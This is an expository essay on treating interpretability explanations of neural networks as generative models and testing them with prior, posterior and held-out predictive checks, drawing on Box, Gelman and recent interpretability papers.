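# Testing interpretability explanations as generative models of network behavior

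## What it means to treat an explanation as a generative model

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function turns inputs such as text or images into useful outputs. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers. The activation of one part of the network is the vector of numbers that part computes on a given input. Anyone who has the weights can read every activation, but this doesn't show what the numbers do. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. It produces explanations, which are claims about how some part of a trained network (the target network) produces some behavior.

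Four kinds of explanation are most common. A circuit is a small set of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a task, such as closing a bracket that a language model opened ten words earlier. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some property from activations, such as a linear map from the activations on a city's name to the city's latitude and longitude. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each of these directions is called a feature, and one feature might be active on legal contracts and little else. An English description states what makes a neuron or feature active, for instance "pictures of striped animals".

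An explanation of a network's behavior should hold beyond the examples that suggested it. If a neuron responds to striped animals, its activations on new photographs should follow a pattern that a researcher can write down in advance. Treating the explanation as a generative model means writing that pattern as a probability distribution, in enough detail that a computer can draw artificial activations or outputs from it, and then checking whether the real ones look like the artificial ones.

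### A late bus

Suppose a commuter keeps a diary through the winter and concludes that the morning bus is late one day in five, regardless of whether it was late the day before. That conclusion is a generative model, which is a recipe that uses chance to produce the kind of data the commuter observes. The commuter could follow the recipe with five shuffled cards, one of them marked, by drawing a card for each of the twenty working days in a month, putting it back each time, and writing "late" whenever the marked card turns up. The invented month is a replicate, and a computer can produce ten thousand of them in a moment. The diary for March, which the commuter did not use to form the rule, is held-out data.

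To run a predictive check, the commuter picks a number that can be computed from any month (a discrepancy statistic), computes it for the replicates and the real March, and checks whether the real value would be unusual among the replicates. Say the bus was late on four days in March. The replicates also average four late days, so the model fits very well on that statistic. But the four days were Monday to Thursday of a single week, and only about 2 percent of replicates contain a run of four or more late days. This is a fair reason to doubt the model if the commuter chose the longest run as a statistic before opening the March diary. The number of late days is still consistent with a rate of one in five, so the problem is probably the assumption that the bus is late "regardless of what it did the day before", since roadworks would make it late several days running.

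Perhaps the commuter meant to claim only the rate. If so, the independence of different days was an auxiliary assumption, which the commuter added because the rate alone was not enough to predict data. Explanations of networks need such assumptions too. For example, "responds to striped animals" doesn't specify how strongly the neuron responds or how often it misfires. An explanation model is the explanation plus every assumption needed to predict data, and a predictive check always tests them all together.

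### Box's cycle

The statistician George Box made this kind of check part of a general account of how scientists learn. In 1976 he described an iteration between theory and practice, and he gave it a statistical form in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980): an investigator proposes a tentative model, estimates its unknown quantities as though the model were true, criticizes it by comparing it with data, revises it, and repeats the process. *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) describes the same person alternating between the roles of the model's sponsor and its critic.

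Estimation and criticism use different parts of the model. Write y for the data, θ for the unknown quantities (the bus's true rate of lateness) and M for the model. The joint distribution of data and unknowns splits into two factors:

p(y, θ | M) = p(θ | y, M) · p(y | M)

The factor p(θ | y, M) is the posterior distribution, which describes what the data imply about θ if the model holds. The factor p(y | M) is the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of every possible dataset if the model holds. One can compute it before any data arrive. Only the predictive distribution is relevant to whether the model is good.

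*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives a small example that fits the bus well enough to show why. The prior for the rate centers on 0.2, with the weight of twenty earlier trials. In ten new trials, three successes would be unsurprising, with a predictive probability of about 0.17, but eight would have a probability of only about 0.001. Eight successes would make the model very hard to believe, yet the posterior would be a smooth, ordinary-looking curve with its mean at 0.4. Someone who looked only at that curve would report a lateness rate of 40 percent, with error bars, and miss the problem. Box therefore uses Bayesian inference to estimate parameters and a frequentist check, how often the model would produce data like these, to criticize the model.

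In his lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks*, Blei (2011) distinguishes criticizing a model from choosing the best of several. The critic asks whether the model is good enough and in what ways it isn't, then uses the answer to revise it. This distinction matters for interpretability because a circuit that beats every rival on some score may still fail badly as an account of the behavior.

Box was writing for people whose data were expensive. He complained that students learned statistics on fixed "data sets", on which one expert finds three outliers while another applies a transformation and finds only one. A working scientist would collect another observation to settle the question. Researchers can almost always do this with a neural network. Each new activation takes one run of the network, so they can set aside large amounts of data for checking. They can also choose the inputs and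 intervene, which means setting an internal value by hand and observing what follows. When critics object that a predictive check uses the same data for fitting and testing, Blei replies that there is enough data to hold some out for testing, which is close to literally true for activations.

Activations are easy to collect, but the labels that go with them often aren't. Checking a sentiment probe on a million new sentences requires a person or an automated system to judge the sentiment of each one. With so much data, a check will also detect discrepancies too small to matter, so a rejection is no longer informative on its own, and the explanation has to be judged by the size of the discrepancy.

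### Where the proposal comes from

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to fully stating the idea for neural networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that "predicted" the emotions in the pictures, because they had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem, since several of its methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

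Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a parameter of a statistical model, inferred with uncertainty from records of the network's computation. The explanation becomes a surrogate model, a simpler model used to answer questions about the network, including questions about interventions. A researcher specifies the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error in advance. One of their suggestions for future work, a Bayesian version, comes closest to a generative model in the sense of the bus. It has a prior over explanations and a likelihood that gives the probability of the recorded activations and outputs under each explanation. They call the framework tentative.

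Parts of this approach are older. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, had already recast the search for important input features as a set of statistical tests with a controlled rate of false discoveries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer networks into understandable mechanisms. Box mostly adds the criticism step to the work of Méloux and colleagues. Méloux and colleagues measure the inadequacy of a whole class of explanations by its residual risk, the average error that remains for the best explanation in the class. A high residual risk means that no explanation in the class answers the questions well, but it does not locate the fault.

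The word "generative" also has a narrower use in this literature. *SAGE* (2025), a system that writes English descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, tests them for "generative accuracy". A language model writes new sentences from the description alone, and the score is based on how many of them push the feature above half of its highest activation in the original top examples. This tests a prediction that can fail, but the description is used to generate inputs, whereas a generative model in Box's sense generates the data, including the weak and middling activations on ordinary text.

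### Description or model

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, also want the field to learn from statistics, but they borrow a different idea. They treat an explanation as a statistic of a function, meaning a rule that takes the function, a distribution over inputs and possibly one particular input, and returns a short vector. The network's average error, a gradient and a fairness measure are all statistics in this sense. They require a statistic to have an interpretation, which is a clear link to some intuitive question, and they think many popular methods lack one. Different techniques for scoring which input features matter give very different answers, so they can't all be formalizing the same notion of "matters". Probes and sparse autoencoders also fit the scheme, since researchers who use them are doing statistics on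 a dataset of activations.

The demand for a clear question seems right, and it applies equally to a discrepancy statistic. Still, a model can be refuted in a way that a description can't. The mean height of a school class just summarizes the class, but the claim that heights in the class follow a bell curve could be false.

The two papers differ most on causal claims. Méloux and colleagues accept the descriptive view for questions about what a network does when nobody interferes with it. But "this component implements this step" is a claim about what would happen if someone changed the component, and they hold that evaluating it requires a causal model. Bordt and colleagues list the belief that explanations reveal causal relations in the real world as a common misreading. That warning concerns, say, whether a gene causes a disease, not whether a neuron affects an output, so the two papers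 don't directly contradict each other. The measured effect of an intervention could even count as another statistic, because Bordt and colleagues' definition can cover a network's parameters. But an explanation of a mechanism should also predict the effect of an intervention that nobody has tried, which a list of measured effects does not do.

### Why a deterministic network needs statistics

One could object that a trained network, unlike a bus, seems to leave nothing to be uncertain about. Apart from the random choice of output words in a chatbot, the same input gives the same activations every time, and researchers can inspect every intermediate number.

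Treating an explanation of a behavior as a generative model means, in part, treating it as a claim about the distribution of a network's activations and outputs. Méloux and colleagues describe sampling from this distribution by drawing a random input of the kind being studied, running the network, and recording its activations. Because the network is a fixed function, the distribution of inputs determines exactly one distribution over activations and outputs. The input distribution therefore has to be specified before testing starts, and Méloux and colleagues exclude systems without a fixed one from their framework. They also exclude exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses.

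The other part is that an explanation leaves most of the computation out. Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, let a(x) be the activation that the explanation mentions, and let g(a(x)) be the output that the explanation predicts from it. The remainder is

r(x) = f(x) − g(a(x))

For any single input, r(x) is a fixed number that can be computed, but it varies across inputs in ways the explanation doesn't account for. So an explanation model has to include some claim about r, such as how large it typically is, whether it averages out to zero, or whether it is related to a(x). These claims are probabilistic, and they can be wrong. A complete copy of the network would make r zero for every input without explaining anything.

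The objection is right that determinism makes some statistical tests useless. Statisticians often test whether an outcome is independent of one feature once all the other features are known. Burns and colleagues point out that a neural network's output never is, because it is an exact function of the inputs and any change to a feature will shift it, even if only slightly. Given enough precision, the test will always reject independence, so the rejection is uninformative. They instead test whether the output is surprising compared with the outputs the network gives when the feature is replaced with plausible random values. The randomness comes from these replacement values, which the researcher draws from a chosen distribution.

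### One score or a check

Most papers evaluate an explanation with a fidelity score, a single number for how well it matches the network, such as a probe's accuracy, the share of a behavior that a circuit reproduces, or the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A predictive check uses the explanation to simulate data and compares the result with the real data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a probe reads sentiment from activations and is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out sentences, a score of 90 percent. The proposed explanation is that the activation encodes sentiment and the 100 errors are noise, equally likely on any sentence. Suppose also that 200 of the sentences contain a negation. If every sentence has a 0.1 probability of error, about 95 in 100 simulated datasets will have between 12 and 28 errors among those 200. The real data have 60. The probe's accuracy is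 still 90 percent, but the explanation of its errors is wrong, and the obvious revision is that the activation tracks positive and negative words mostly regardless of whether they are negated.

The check used the spread of values expected under the explanation model as its reference, and it tested for one specific kind of error. Scores often do neither. *SAGE* measures predictive accuracy on held-out text by the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which stays the same if every prediction is half as large as it should be. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that even massive changes to the concept labels left many common scores for neuron explanations unchanged.

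Attaching a p-value to a single overall score would give a reference for judging the score but wouldn't show where the fault lies. Bailey and Box make this point about their own overall check, the probability of data no more likely than the observed data, and recommend separate checks that are each sensitive to one suspected fault. They try this on a textbook example by the statistician Morris DeGroot, with ten observations and a bell-curve model. The mean and the variance both agree with the prior beliefs, but they cannot check whether the observations follow a bell curve because DeGroot printed only the summary figures. Similarly, when a paper publishes a probe's accuracy without the individual predictions, readers cannot run checks that depend on those predictions.

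## Writing an explanation as a probability model

A predictive check needs replicates, and a computer can't draw them from a sentence such as "this feature is active on legal contracts". Someone first has to translate the sentence into a probability distribution. Much of that distribution will come from the translator rather than the explanation, so it is useful to record which parts came from each.

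### From a sentence to a distribution

The researcher first sets the scope by choosing which inputs, layers (successive stages of the network's computation) and tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes as units) the explanation covers. For the contract feature, the scope might be English web pages, layer 15, and every token except the marker at the start of each text. The feature might behave quite differently on source code, which a claim with this scope wouldn't cover.

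The next step is to list the quantities the model predicts and the quantities it takes as given. Here the model could take as given whether a page is a contract, and predict how strongly the feature is active on each token. The list includes what the network writes next only if the explanation makes a claim about it.

For each quantity on the list, the researcher writes down only what the explanation implies. "Active on legal contracts" implies that the feature is active more often on contracts than elsewhere, and presumably much more often. It doesn't specify the two rates, the strength of a typical activation, or whether activity on one token makes activity on the next more likely.

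The last step fills those gaps. In an invented example, the feature is active on 60 percent of contract tokens and 0.1 percent of other tokens in one set of pages. The researcher adopts these rates, draws the strength of each activation from a histogram of recorded strengths, and treats the tokens as independent. The computer can now produce replicates. Only the large gap between the two rates comes from the explanation. Everything else is an auxiliary assumption, and the researcher should mark it as one before running any check. In doubtful cases, the researcher can ask whether the person who proposed the explanation would withdraw it if the assumption were false. The histogram is auxiliary by this test, because a different distribution of strengths would not be a reason to give up the contract explanation.

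Auxiliary assumptions also imply predictions. If tokens are independent, 95 percent of replicated contracts of 1,000 tokens have between 570 and 630 active tokens. Real contracts probably vary far more, since some are mostly definitions and others mostly price lists. Giving each contract its own rate, spread widely around 60 percent, would allow for this variation without changing the explanation.

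### Queries, explanations and errors

Méloux and colleagues have a more general notation for some of these choices. They define an interpretability task by three ingredients:

- μ, a distribution over queries. A query q is any well-defined question about the network on the chosen inputs, such as what it would output if someone set a certain activation to zero.
- ℰ, the class of admissible explanations, for instance all linear probes on one layer.
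- D, a measure of the error between two answers.

Write q(network) for the network's true answer to a query and S_e(q) for the answer that explanation e gives. The risk of the explanation is its average error over queries:

L(e) = E_{q∼μ} [ D( q(network), S_e(q) ) ]

Probe accuracy fits this framework. Each query gives the activations on an input, with no intervention, and the answer is the label that goes with them. The admissible explanations are linear maps from activations to labels. D is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, so the risk is one minus the accuracy. The sentiment probe with 90 percent accuracy therefore has an estimated risk of 0.1.

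For circuit faithfulness, ℰ contains the subgraphs of the network's computation. Each query ablates (overwrites) all values outside the candidate circuit and records the resulting outputs. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Scores based on interchange interventions, which copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, fit the same formula.

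The notation is useful because papers usually fix μ by convention without discussing it, although a different μ can change which explanation ranks best. Méloux and colleagues concede that the framework allows researchers to choose a task that favors a preferred explanation, as long as they report the choice.

An explanation can have low risk without being a probability model, because its answer S_e(q) can be a bare label instead of a full distribution. A probe that outputs only "positive", for example, doesn't indicate where to expect its errors. The scope and the list of quantities correspond roughly to μ, and the explanation is a member of ℰ. The auxiliary assumptions appear in the triple only if the researcher requires every answer to be a distribution.

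### A sparse autoencoder as a latent-variable model

Let h be an activation with d numbers. A sparse autoencoder turns h into a code z, a longer list of m numbers of which nearly all are zero, and then rebuilds the activation as b + Wz. The columns of the matrix W are the dictionary directions, and b is a constant offset. Adding the part that the reconstruction misses gives

h = b + Wz + ε

This has the form of a latent-variable model, in which hidden quantities (z) produce the observed ones (h). Generating an artificial activation involves drawing a code z, multiplying it by W, and adding b and noise ε. Training supplies W, b and an encoder that estimates z from h, but it doesn't supply the distributions of z and ε, which are both needed to draw samples.

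It might seem that the training objective contains these distributions. A common objective is to minimize

‖h − b − Wz‖² + λ Σ z_j

where the z_j are the non-negative entries of the code and λ sets how strongly training favors small ones. Up to constants, this is the negative logarithm of a probability. The squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every direction, and the penalty corresponds to independent exponential distributions with rate λ/2σ². But a draw from an exponential distribution is never exactly zero. Replicates from this model would have every feature in the dictionary active on every token, which is the opposite of what the method is for.

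The researcher has to choose a distribution for z, and reasonable choices differ. For example, a hypothetical dictionary might have 16,000 features, each active on one token in 320, so that an average of 50 features are active per token.

| Distribution of the code z | Active features on 95 percent of tokens | Tokens per million with two given features both active |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature switches on independently | 36 to 64 | about 10 |
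| Exactly 50 features, picked at random | always 50 | about 10 |
| Each text has one of 20 topics, each with its own 800 features, which switch on independently | 37 to 63 | about 195 for features of the same topic, otherwise 0 |
| Codes copied from real tokens | same as the real codes | same as the real codes |

All these models use the same W and treat activations as sums of a few dictionary directions. Counting active features would hardly distinguish the model with independent features from the one with topics, but counting pairs of features that are active together would distinguish them immediately. Copying real codes is the safest choice for testing only W and the noise, but a model that copies the codes can't be wrong about them, so it doesn't explain them.

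The distribution of z also affects whether the directions mean anything. If each entry of z followed a standard Gaussian distribution instead of a sparse one, Wz and WRz would have the same distribution for any rotation R, so a different set of directions would predict the same activations. The claim that these directions are the network's units therefore depends on the sparse distribution of z, which the method specifies only vaguely. Méloux and colleagues cite a more general result that when hidden concepts produce activations through some unknown function, the activations alone don't determine the concepts.

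The noise distribution needs to be chosen with the same care. If each activation has 2,048 numbers and the noise on each is independent and Gaussian with equal variance, the squared length of ε has a standard deviation of only 3 percent of its mean. The model then predicts that the autoencoder reconstructs every token about equally badly. A handful of tokens with double the usual error would refute this noise assumption without being evidence against the dictionary. Using noise that grows with the length of h, or errors copied from real tokens, would make the model less likely to fail for this reason.

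The natural language autoencoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) has a similar gap. It uses a text description in place of z.

### A circuit and everything outside it

A circuit explanation leaves out the rest of the network. The internal values on input x can be split into those inside the circuit, c(x), and those outside it, o(x), so that the output is y = F(c(x), o(x)). The explanation gives a rule for c(x) and for its effect on y, but the researcher also needs a rule for o(x) to predict y. Proponents usually say that the rest "doesn't matter" for the task, which can mean several things.

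In a toy network from Méloux and colleagues, a circuit's risk (here, its error rate) depends on how the nodes outside it are ablated, a choice that isn't part of the circuit. The network's input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two internal nodes, A and B, copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The proposed circuit is A alone. Méloux and colleagues ablate B to 0, so the circuit outputs X, as the full network does, and its risk is 0. If B is set to 1 instead, the output is always 1, which is wrong when X is 0, so the risk is 1 − p. If B takes its value from another randomly chosen input, the circuit is wrong when X is 0 and the borrowed value is 1, so the risk is p(1 − p). For p = ½, the three risks are 0, 50 and 25 percent.

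Replacing each value outside the explanation with its value on a random input probably comes closest to what "doesn't matter" should mean, because it keeps those values realistic and removes only their connection to the current input. Setting them to zero can put the network in a state that no input produces.

An explanation of a circuit in a language model needs a numerical rule. Suppose a circuit is thought to decide when to close a bracket. Let s be the network's score for a closing bracket minus its score for the best alternative, and suppose (again with invented numbers) that the rule gives s = 3 when a bracket is due and s = −3 when it isn't. The rest of the network adds a remainder r. If r is always zero, the model predicts that the network never makes a mistake, and a single score of 2.9 refutes it. If r is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, unrelated to the input, the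 model predicts that the network misses 2.3 percent of due brackets in every kind of text.

Suppose a quarter of the texts are source code, and r has a standard deviation of about 2.45 in code and 1 in prose, which leaves the overall variance unchanged. The network then misses 11 percent of due brackets in code and about 0.1 percent in prose. The overall miss rate is 2.9 percent, which barely distinguishes this model from the one with uniform noise. A researcher who believes the circuit works equally well everywhere should say so, which makes the noise assumption part of the explanation.

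### Activation modeling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, studies distributions over activations for a different reason. It wants to estimate the probability that an AI system does something catastrophic, even when this is so rare that billions of test runs might not contain a case. ARC's post *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a simple example. Suppose a detector flags an output only when it is too large in 20 directions at once, and the feature behind each direction is active one time in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. One can make this estimate without observing a flagged output, but it depends entirely on the features being independent.

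The center's overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, uses the name "activation model" for a probability distribution over a network's internal activations, and treats such a model as one possible form of explanation. The 2024 proposal builds one layer by layer:

1. Choose a family of distributions for each layer, for instance all Gaussians.
2. Start with the distribution of inputs, P₀.
3. Given the model P_i for layer i, work out what the next layer would do to activations drawn from P_i, and let P_{i+1} be the member of the family that approximates the result best.
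4. Repeat up to the output, and read off the probability of the behavior.

If the network is likely to show the behavior, the chain of distributions is supposed to explain why. Researchers build this chain without running the network on actual inputs, so every recorded activation is held-out data for the model. This is an advantage over explanations that researchers fit to samples.

In the center's Gaussian example, the best approximation (the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true result) has the same mean and covariance as the true result. What this loses can be seen in a single neuron. If a neuron's input follows a standard Gaussian distribution and it applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, its output is exactly 0 half of the time and has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation gives a quarter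 of its probability to negative outputs, which the neuron can't produce. It also gives outputs above 3 a probability of about 4 in a million, when the true figure is 1,350 in a million. An error by a factor of 300 after one layer makes the approximation unusable for estimating rare events.

Measurements on real networks also count against the Gaussian. Chapman and Farvardin (2024) say that many applications implicitly treat the features of image networks as Gaussian, and they reject that assumption in their title, *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*. *Beyond Gaussian*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted standard distributions to language-model activations. In the GPT-2 models, a heavy-tailed t-distribution fit best in 37 percent of cases, and logistic and similar curves were common among the rest. In Pythia-160m, another small model, the distribution of last-layer activations had two peaks.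 The difference from a Gaussian matters most in the tails. More than four standard deviations above the mean, a logistic distribution has about 22 times as much probability as a Gaussian.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests a simpler use of the Gaussian, on outputs only. It tries to estimate how often language models with one, two and four layers produce certain rare tokens, whose true probabilities are between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One method fits a Gaussian to the difference between the rare token's score and the highest score. The center's summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, describes this method as barely better than always giving the best constant guess.

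Another of their methods splits the network's last activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part. This turns n recorded vectors into n² artificial ones. With 65,000 recordings, that is over four billion, enough to contain rare events that the recordings lack. This method did better than the Gaussian, but both did worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare token likely and corrects for the search.

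ARC's post also includes an activation model less crude than a Gaussian. It describes a layer as a sum of feature directions and draws each direction's strength independently from its own distribution. This is a sparse autoencoder with an explicit distribution over feature strengths added. A draft that accompanied the post, *Analytically Learning VAEs* (2024), adds Gaussian noise and calculates the training objective analytically instead of estimating it from samples, because samples might never contain the features behind a catastrophe. The calculation requires that each layer add at most one nonlinear direction, and the draft calls its applicability "fairly narrow".

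ARC's post names two flaws that a richer family of distributions wouldn't fix. One is that a layer-by-layer model doesn't keep track of how the network computed each value. Suppose h is a complicated function that returns 1 on half of all inputs, with no pattern that the activation model can capture. The first layer passes on the input x together with h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1, but the activation model treats the two results as independent coin flips and gives that output a probability of 0.5.

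Modeling all layers jointly would fix this case but lead to the other flaw. A joint model may give some probability to combinations of activations that no input can produce. In that case, if the network has a step that checks its own consistency, the model will wrongly predict that the check sometimes fails. If the model allows only possible combinations, it is equivalent to some distribution of real inputs, and it gives no probability to a rare behavior unless that distribution includes an input that triggers the behavior. ARC therefore suggested that a good estimate might come from a set of averages and correlations that no actual distribution has. Such an explanation could still predict individual numbers, but nobody could draw replicates from it.

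### Activation models since 2024

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for general rules that such estimates should obey. Their guiding principle is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For an explanation model, this would mean that the remainder r averages zero and is uncorrelated with anything the explanation already uses, since any correlation could have improved the prediction. They tried several formal versions of this principle and weren't satisfied with any of them.

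The center has had more success since it narrowed its target to beating random sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) improves directly on the Gaussian method by passing cumulants from layer to layer. The first two orders of cumulants are the mean and the covariance. The higher orders are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. The method is applied to multilayer perceptrons (stacks of fully connected layers) with random weights and Gaussian inputs. For wide networks of fixed depth, when the required accuracy is high enough, it is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

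So the Gaussian can be corrected, at least when the weights are random and there is no learned mechanism to explain. Trained networks are harder. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a post by a researcher at the center, describes a plan for them. If a trained network differs greatly from the estimate that works for random networks, some structure must be responsible, and describing that structure should correct the estimate. According to the post, the center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. The post also lists realistic input distributions as largely unexplored and says they have to come from data, since how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, for example, can't be calculated.

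A commenter on the forum copy of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* had raised a related worry. The commenter read ARC's explanations as ways of declaring that one part of a system is noise, or that two parts are independent, and asked which independence assumption would account for the way an image network handles the random texture of a cat's fur. The commenter thought the field should have at least some guesses at this level of detail. That seems a fair demand. Choosing an auxiliary assumption for a particular network is harder than stating one in general, and the theory so far gives little help with the choice.

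### Prediction without explanation

It is also possible to skip the explanation and learn the distribution of activations directly. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, did this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They collected one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama language model reading web text. During training they mixed each activation z₀ with random noise n,

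z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t n

for t between 0 and 1, and taught a network to predict n − z₀, the direction from the data to the noise. To generate an activation, the network starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the reverse direction. They call the result a Generative Latent Prior. Its only structural assumptions are those of the diffusion network, so there is no dictionary and no sparsity.

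The samples resemble real activations by the measures that Luo and colleagues report. On the smaller Llama model, samples from the largest prior had a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from real activations, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations. Reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder scored 1.99, even though they started from real activations. These scores are limited evidence because the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. A single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would score close to 0.22, despite its faults.

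Another test is harder for a crude model to pass. Luo and colleagues mixed real activations half and half with noise, denoised them with the prior, and put the results back into the larger Llama model. This raised the model's loss, its average prediction error on text, by 0.05, whereas using a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions raised it by 0.20.

The prior explains very little. The largest version for the smaller Llama model has 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as that whole language model, although it models only the middle layer's activations. It generates activations for single tokens without reference to any text, so it doesn't predict which inputs produce which activations or what the network does with them. In a comparison over 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, Luo and colleagues found that individual neurons inside the prior track concepts better than sparse autoencoder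 features do, but those neurons also need to be explained.

The prior can also improve steering. Researchers often steer a language model by adding a direction to its activations, but a strong push tends to produce broken, repetitive text. Luo and colleagues add noise to the steered activation and then use the prior to remove it, which moves the activation back toward values that the network normally produces. With 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, this produced more fluent text in which the intended concept was equally strong, as judged by another language model.

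The prior could also be a reference for predictive checks. Suppose replicates from a sparse autoencoder model fail to match real activations on some statistic, such as how often two features are active together. If samples from the prior match on that statistic, the pattern is regular enough for a model to learn, and the autoencoder model has left it out.

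## Running a predictive check on held-out data

Once an explanation model can produce replicates, the check takes a few lines of code. It is harder to decide which data to use for estimating the model's unknown parameters and which to use for testing it, and most of the statistical literature on predictive checks is about that decision.

### From replicates to a p-value

Take the bracket circuit with the same noise everywhere, which implies that the network misses 2.3 percent of due brackets in any kind of text. A researcher collects 4,000 new documents, picks one place in each where a bracket is due, and proceeds as follows:

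1. Simulate 4,000 due brackets with a 0.023 probability of a miss at each. This is one replicate, y_rep. Draw R = 999 of them.
2. Compute the discrepancy statistic d on every replicate. Here d is the number of misses.
3. Run the network on the real documents and compute d(y).
4. Count the replicates whose value is at least as large as the real one, and report

p = (1 + number of replicates with d(y_rep) ≥ d(y)) / (R + 1)

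The 999 replicates average 92 misses. If the network missed 116, and 8 replicates had at least that many, then p = (8 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.009. Many papers report the plain proportion, 8/999. Adding one to both counts avoids a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of replicates can justify.

A p-value close to 1 would mean that the network missed fewer brackets than the explanation predicts. If a mismatch in either direction counts against the explanation, the researcher doubles the smaller tail proportion. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) advises plotting the real value on a histogram of the replicated ones whenever possible, because the plot also shows the size of the difference (here 116 against 92).

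Each replicate has to match the real data in everything the model takes as given, such as the number of documents and which of them are source code.

A check is calibrated if it rejects a correct model no more often than its stated error rate. The usual way to achieve this is to use a p-value that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when the model is correct, so that it falls below 0.05 in 5 percent of cases. The power of a check is the probability that it rejects a wrong model.

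### Filling in the unknown numbers

The bracket model had no unknown quantities because the researcher had already fixed the noise level. Most explanation models have some, and the replicates depend on how the researcher chooses their values.

In Box's 1980 version, now known as the prior predictive check, the computer draws the unknowns from their prior distribution and then draws data given those values. For the normal model, Bailey and Box first check the standardized residuals, because their distribution doesn't depend on the unknown mean or variance. They then compare the sample variance with its prior, and after that the sample mean. They go on to estimation only if the model passes all three checks. If the prior is very vague, the last two checks no longer apply, but the residual check still works.

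The posterior predictive check, which Guttman proposed in 1967 and Rubin developed in 1984, draws the unknowns from the posterior instead of the prior, so the replicates come from the model after it has been fitted to the data. Gelman and colleagues give an example in which the two checks disagree. They take 100 observations from a normal distribution with known standard deviation 1 and unknown mean, and their prior allows any mean between −100,000 and 100,000. The observations average 5.1, and the largest is 8.1. Under the posterior, the mean is almost certainly close to 5.1, and 149 of 1,000 replicates have a largest absolute value above 8.1, so p is about 0.15. Under the prior, nearly all replicates have a largest absolute value in the thousands, so 8.1 is far too small to fit. The prior check correctly detects a conflict between the data and the prior, although nobody believed that prior.

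Prior predictive checks suit network explanations with no parameters to fit, such as ARC's layer-by-layer activation models, which researchers derive from the weights. A probe or a sparse autoencoder has thousands or millions of fitted parameters and no prior that anyone would defend in detail, so its replicates have to come from the fitted model.

Gelman and colleagues also allowed the discrepancy D to depend on the unknowns θ. For each posterior draw θ_j, the computer simulates a replicate y_rep from θ_j and compares D(y_rep, θ_j) with D(y, θ_j). The p-value is the share of draws in which the replicate's discrepancy is larger. This makes residuals easy to use as a statistic, since a residual is always relative to some value of θ.

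### Using the data twice

The problem with the posterior check is that it uses the same data to estimate the model's parameters and to test the model. Suppose the commuter with the late bus had estimated the rate of lateness from March itself. If the bus was late on 12 of 20 days, the estimate is about 0.6, and the replicates average about 12 late days. The model would have fitted the count of late days whatever had happened in March.

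Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2024), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, work through an example with n observations y₁, …, yₙ, a normal model with unknown mean and known variance σ², and the sample average ȳ as the statistic. With a vague prior, the posterior centers on ȳ, so the replicates' averages do too, and the p-value is close to 0.5. As n grows, it converges to 0.5 even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of a million observations is as erratic as a single one. The p-value only measures how close the posterior mean is to the sample average, which is a property of the fitting method.

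How badly the posterior check is miscalibrated depends on how closely the statistic is tied to the fitted parameters. Moran and colleagues cite a general result from Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000). If the statistic is perfectly correlated with the estimate, the p-value goes to 0.5 whether or not the model is right. If the two are independent, the check is calibrated. Most cases fall between these extremes, and the effect on the p-value is hard to work out.

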